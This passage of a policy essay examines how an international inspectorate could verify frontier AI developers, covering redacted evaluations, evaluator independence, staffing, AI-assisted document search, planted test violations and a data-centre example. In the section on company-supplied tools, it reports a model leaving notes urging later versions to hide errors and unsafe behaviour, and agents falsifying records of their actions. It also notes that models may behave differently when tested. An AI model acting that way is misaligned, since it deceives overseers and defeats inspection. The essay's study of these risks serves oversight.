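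Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might have increased the danger that METR was measuring. The review began before the October arrangement, which limits redaction more tightly.

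An international inspectorate could resolve much of this conflict by sending a few researchers to the company to read the unredacted version and tell member states whether the evidence supported the published conclusion. The public would still have to trust these inspectors, but they would not work for the company or for an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return.

The number of staff needed looks manageable. METR's review of one question at one company took about 138 working days. Four such reviews a year at each of ten developers would take about 5,500 days, or 28 full-time people. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Apollo's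 answer, in effect, is to test only four precise claims, such as whether models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. A small team can do that well, but it may miss problems those claims don't cover.

Private evaluators can pay specialists more than the UN's salary scale allows, and they avoid its hiring rules and can start sooner, but they do not increase the number of specialists. Their independence is also harder to secure. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks more like consultancy, because the main readers are the engineers whose training runs it examines and Goodfire uses its own software platform.

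Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. An inspectorate could go further by choosing the evaluator itself, replacing it every few years and paying it from a common fund. The inspectorate could also receive urgent findings immediately. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles for assessors gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but other governments may need to know about the flaw before the public does.

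Nationality would be a harder problem, because all four of OpenAI's assessors are American or British, as are most other organisations with comparable experience. China would be unlikely to admit them to its laboratories or to trust their reports on OpenAI. The inspectorate could license Chinese evaluators too, but then each side would dispute the other's reports, and international staff would have to resolve the disputes.

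### Can AI do the reading?

Inspectors spend much of their time reading. Training logs, code, electricity records and internal messages run to far more pages than any team could read, but AI models read quickly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its files for possible violations. People would then review what the agents found.

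AI tools could greatly reduce the number of researchers needed. In the earlier example, checking training runs took 300 researchers, at three days per run. If AI tools cut that to one day, 100 researchers would be enough. That is still more than the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, but an inspectorate could plausibly recruit that many.

The three people who investigated the summer's attack on Hugging Face, two of them from METR, spent only six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report described the agents as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. Without the agents, the team would have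 left most of the material unread, and an inspectorate would often have to choose between using agents in this way and leaving material unread.

Newer models may do this work better, but language models used as judges tend to favour their own output. This is a flaw in a tool meant to check someone else's conclusions, and if an inspector asks a model to review its own search, the model may just confirm its mistakes.

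AI tools should be more useful where a person can easily check the result. An inspectorate could use agents to invent tests or find weaknesses in a model, because a person can rerun the test to see whether it works. Agents would be less useful for deciding that a company's files contain no sign of a secret project, because the inspector can't see what the agent missed.

### Who checks a tool that the inspected company supplied?

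The best models for this work will often come from the companies under inspection. This has already happened to a mild degree. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its models, and METR used most of them to analyse data for its review of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this distorted the result. But under a treaty, a government would reasonably object if a developer's own model had searched the developer's files and cleared it.

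A model might mislead inspectors even if the company had not tampered with it. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes for later versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Trager writes that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. A model that behaves like this might conceal a violation that the company's managers do not know about, and might alter the logs before an inspector asks for them.

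Reading a random sample of the documents that a search tool had not flagged would be a weak check on the tool. Suppose it searched 100,000 documents, flagged 500 and missed two that revealed a violation. An inspector who read 500 of the unflagged documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the two.

Planting false evidence works better. The inspectorate could hide 50 invented violations among the files and count how many the tool reported. If it found all 50, inspectors could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 6% of violations of the same kind. The result would not apply to kinds of violation the inspectorate had not thought to plant. The planted files would also have to look ordinary, because research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

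The inspectorate could also run the search twice on its own computers, using models from different developers. An American and a Chinese model would be unlikely to protect the same company, although they might miss the same things if their developers had trained them on similar material. For easier work, such as comparing serial numbers with a register, an open-weight model on those computers should be good enough. The inspectorate might need fewer researchers to read code, but it would have to employ some to test its tools, and they would need to understand how models fail.

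### One data centre and one developer

Combining these methods would work better than relying on any one of them. For example, at the invented data centre with 20,000 chips, a cloud company rents space to an AI developer, a hospital and the defence ministry. The national regulator keeps the chip register and sends updates to the inspectorate. Cameras, seals and meters monitor the halls, and software compares their readings with the approved pattern. An accredited evaluator has six people at the developer's offices, with access to models, code and staff. The inspectorate chose the evaluator and pays it from a common fund. AI tools search the training logs and flag anything odd for the evaluator.

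| Work | Who does most of it | What the international staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chip register | National regulator | Count a random sample |
| Watch the halls | Cameras, meters and software | Install and test the equipment, investigate alarms |
| Approve training runs | National regulator and accredited evaluator | Repeat one check in ten |
| Test the developer's models | Accredited evaluator | Choose the evaluator, read unredacted evidence |
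| Search documents and logs | AI tools | Plant false violations, run a second tool |
| Review national laws and enforcement | Officials on loan from other members | Lead the review team |

Two international technicians would visit the data centre twice a year for two days each time, using eight field days. A team of four would come once a year without warning and stay for three days, using 12. Responding to alarms would add about five. The total is about 25 field days a year, compared with 80 for the quarterly visits in the earlier example. Across 200 similar sites, the organisation would need 100 travelling staff instead of 320.

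The number of international machine-learning researchers would fall even further. If they only repeated one in ten of the 10,000 training-run checks, the inspectorate would need 30 of them instead of 300. But national regulators and private evaluators would still need 300 researchers to do the original checks, unless AI tools sped up the checks. The inspectorate would find recruiting much easier, but the world would need slightly more of these specialists overall.

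Camera monitoring would still need an international inspector from the day the equipment was installed. A camera can show an untouched rack for years while a cable behind it runs to an undeclared room, so an inspector whom the other members trust has to trace the cables before the cameras start. The national regulator could not do this in a defence ministry's data hall, because it works for the same government as the ministry.

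Suppose the network meter in the developer's hall stops for nine hours one night. The cloud company blames a power fault. The regulator accepts the explanation, the evaluator sees nothing unusual in the developer's records, and two AI tools find no gap in the training logs. They may all be right, but if the site is in the United States, the company, the regulator and probably the evaluator are based there too, and a Chinese diplomat on the governing board has little reason to believe any of them.

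Two inspectors would therefore fly out, examine the meter and its seal, and compare the building's electricity records with the developer's logs. They would speak to the night-shift technician without the manager in the room. If they still could not prove what the chips had done during those nine hours, they would have to report that to the board.
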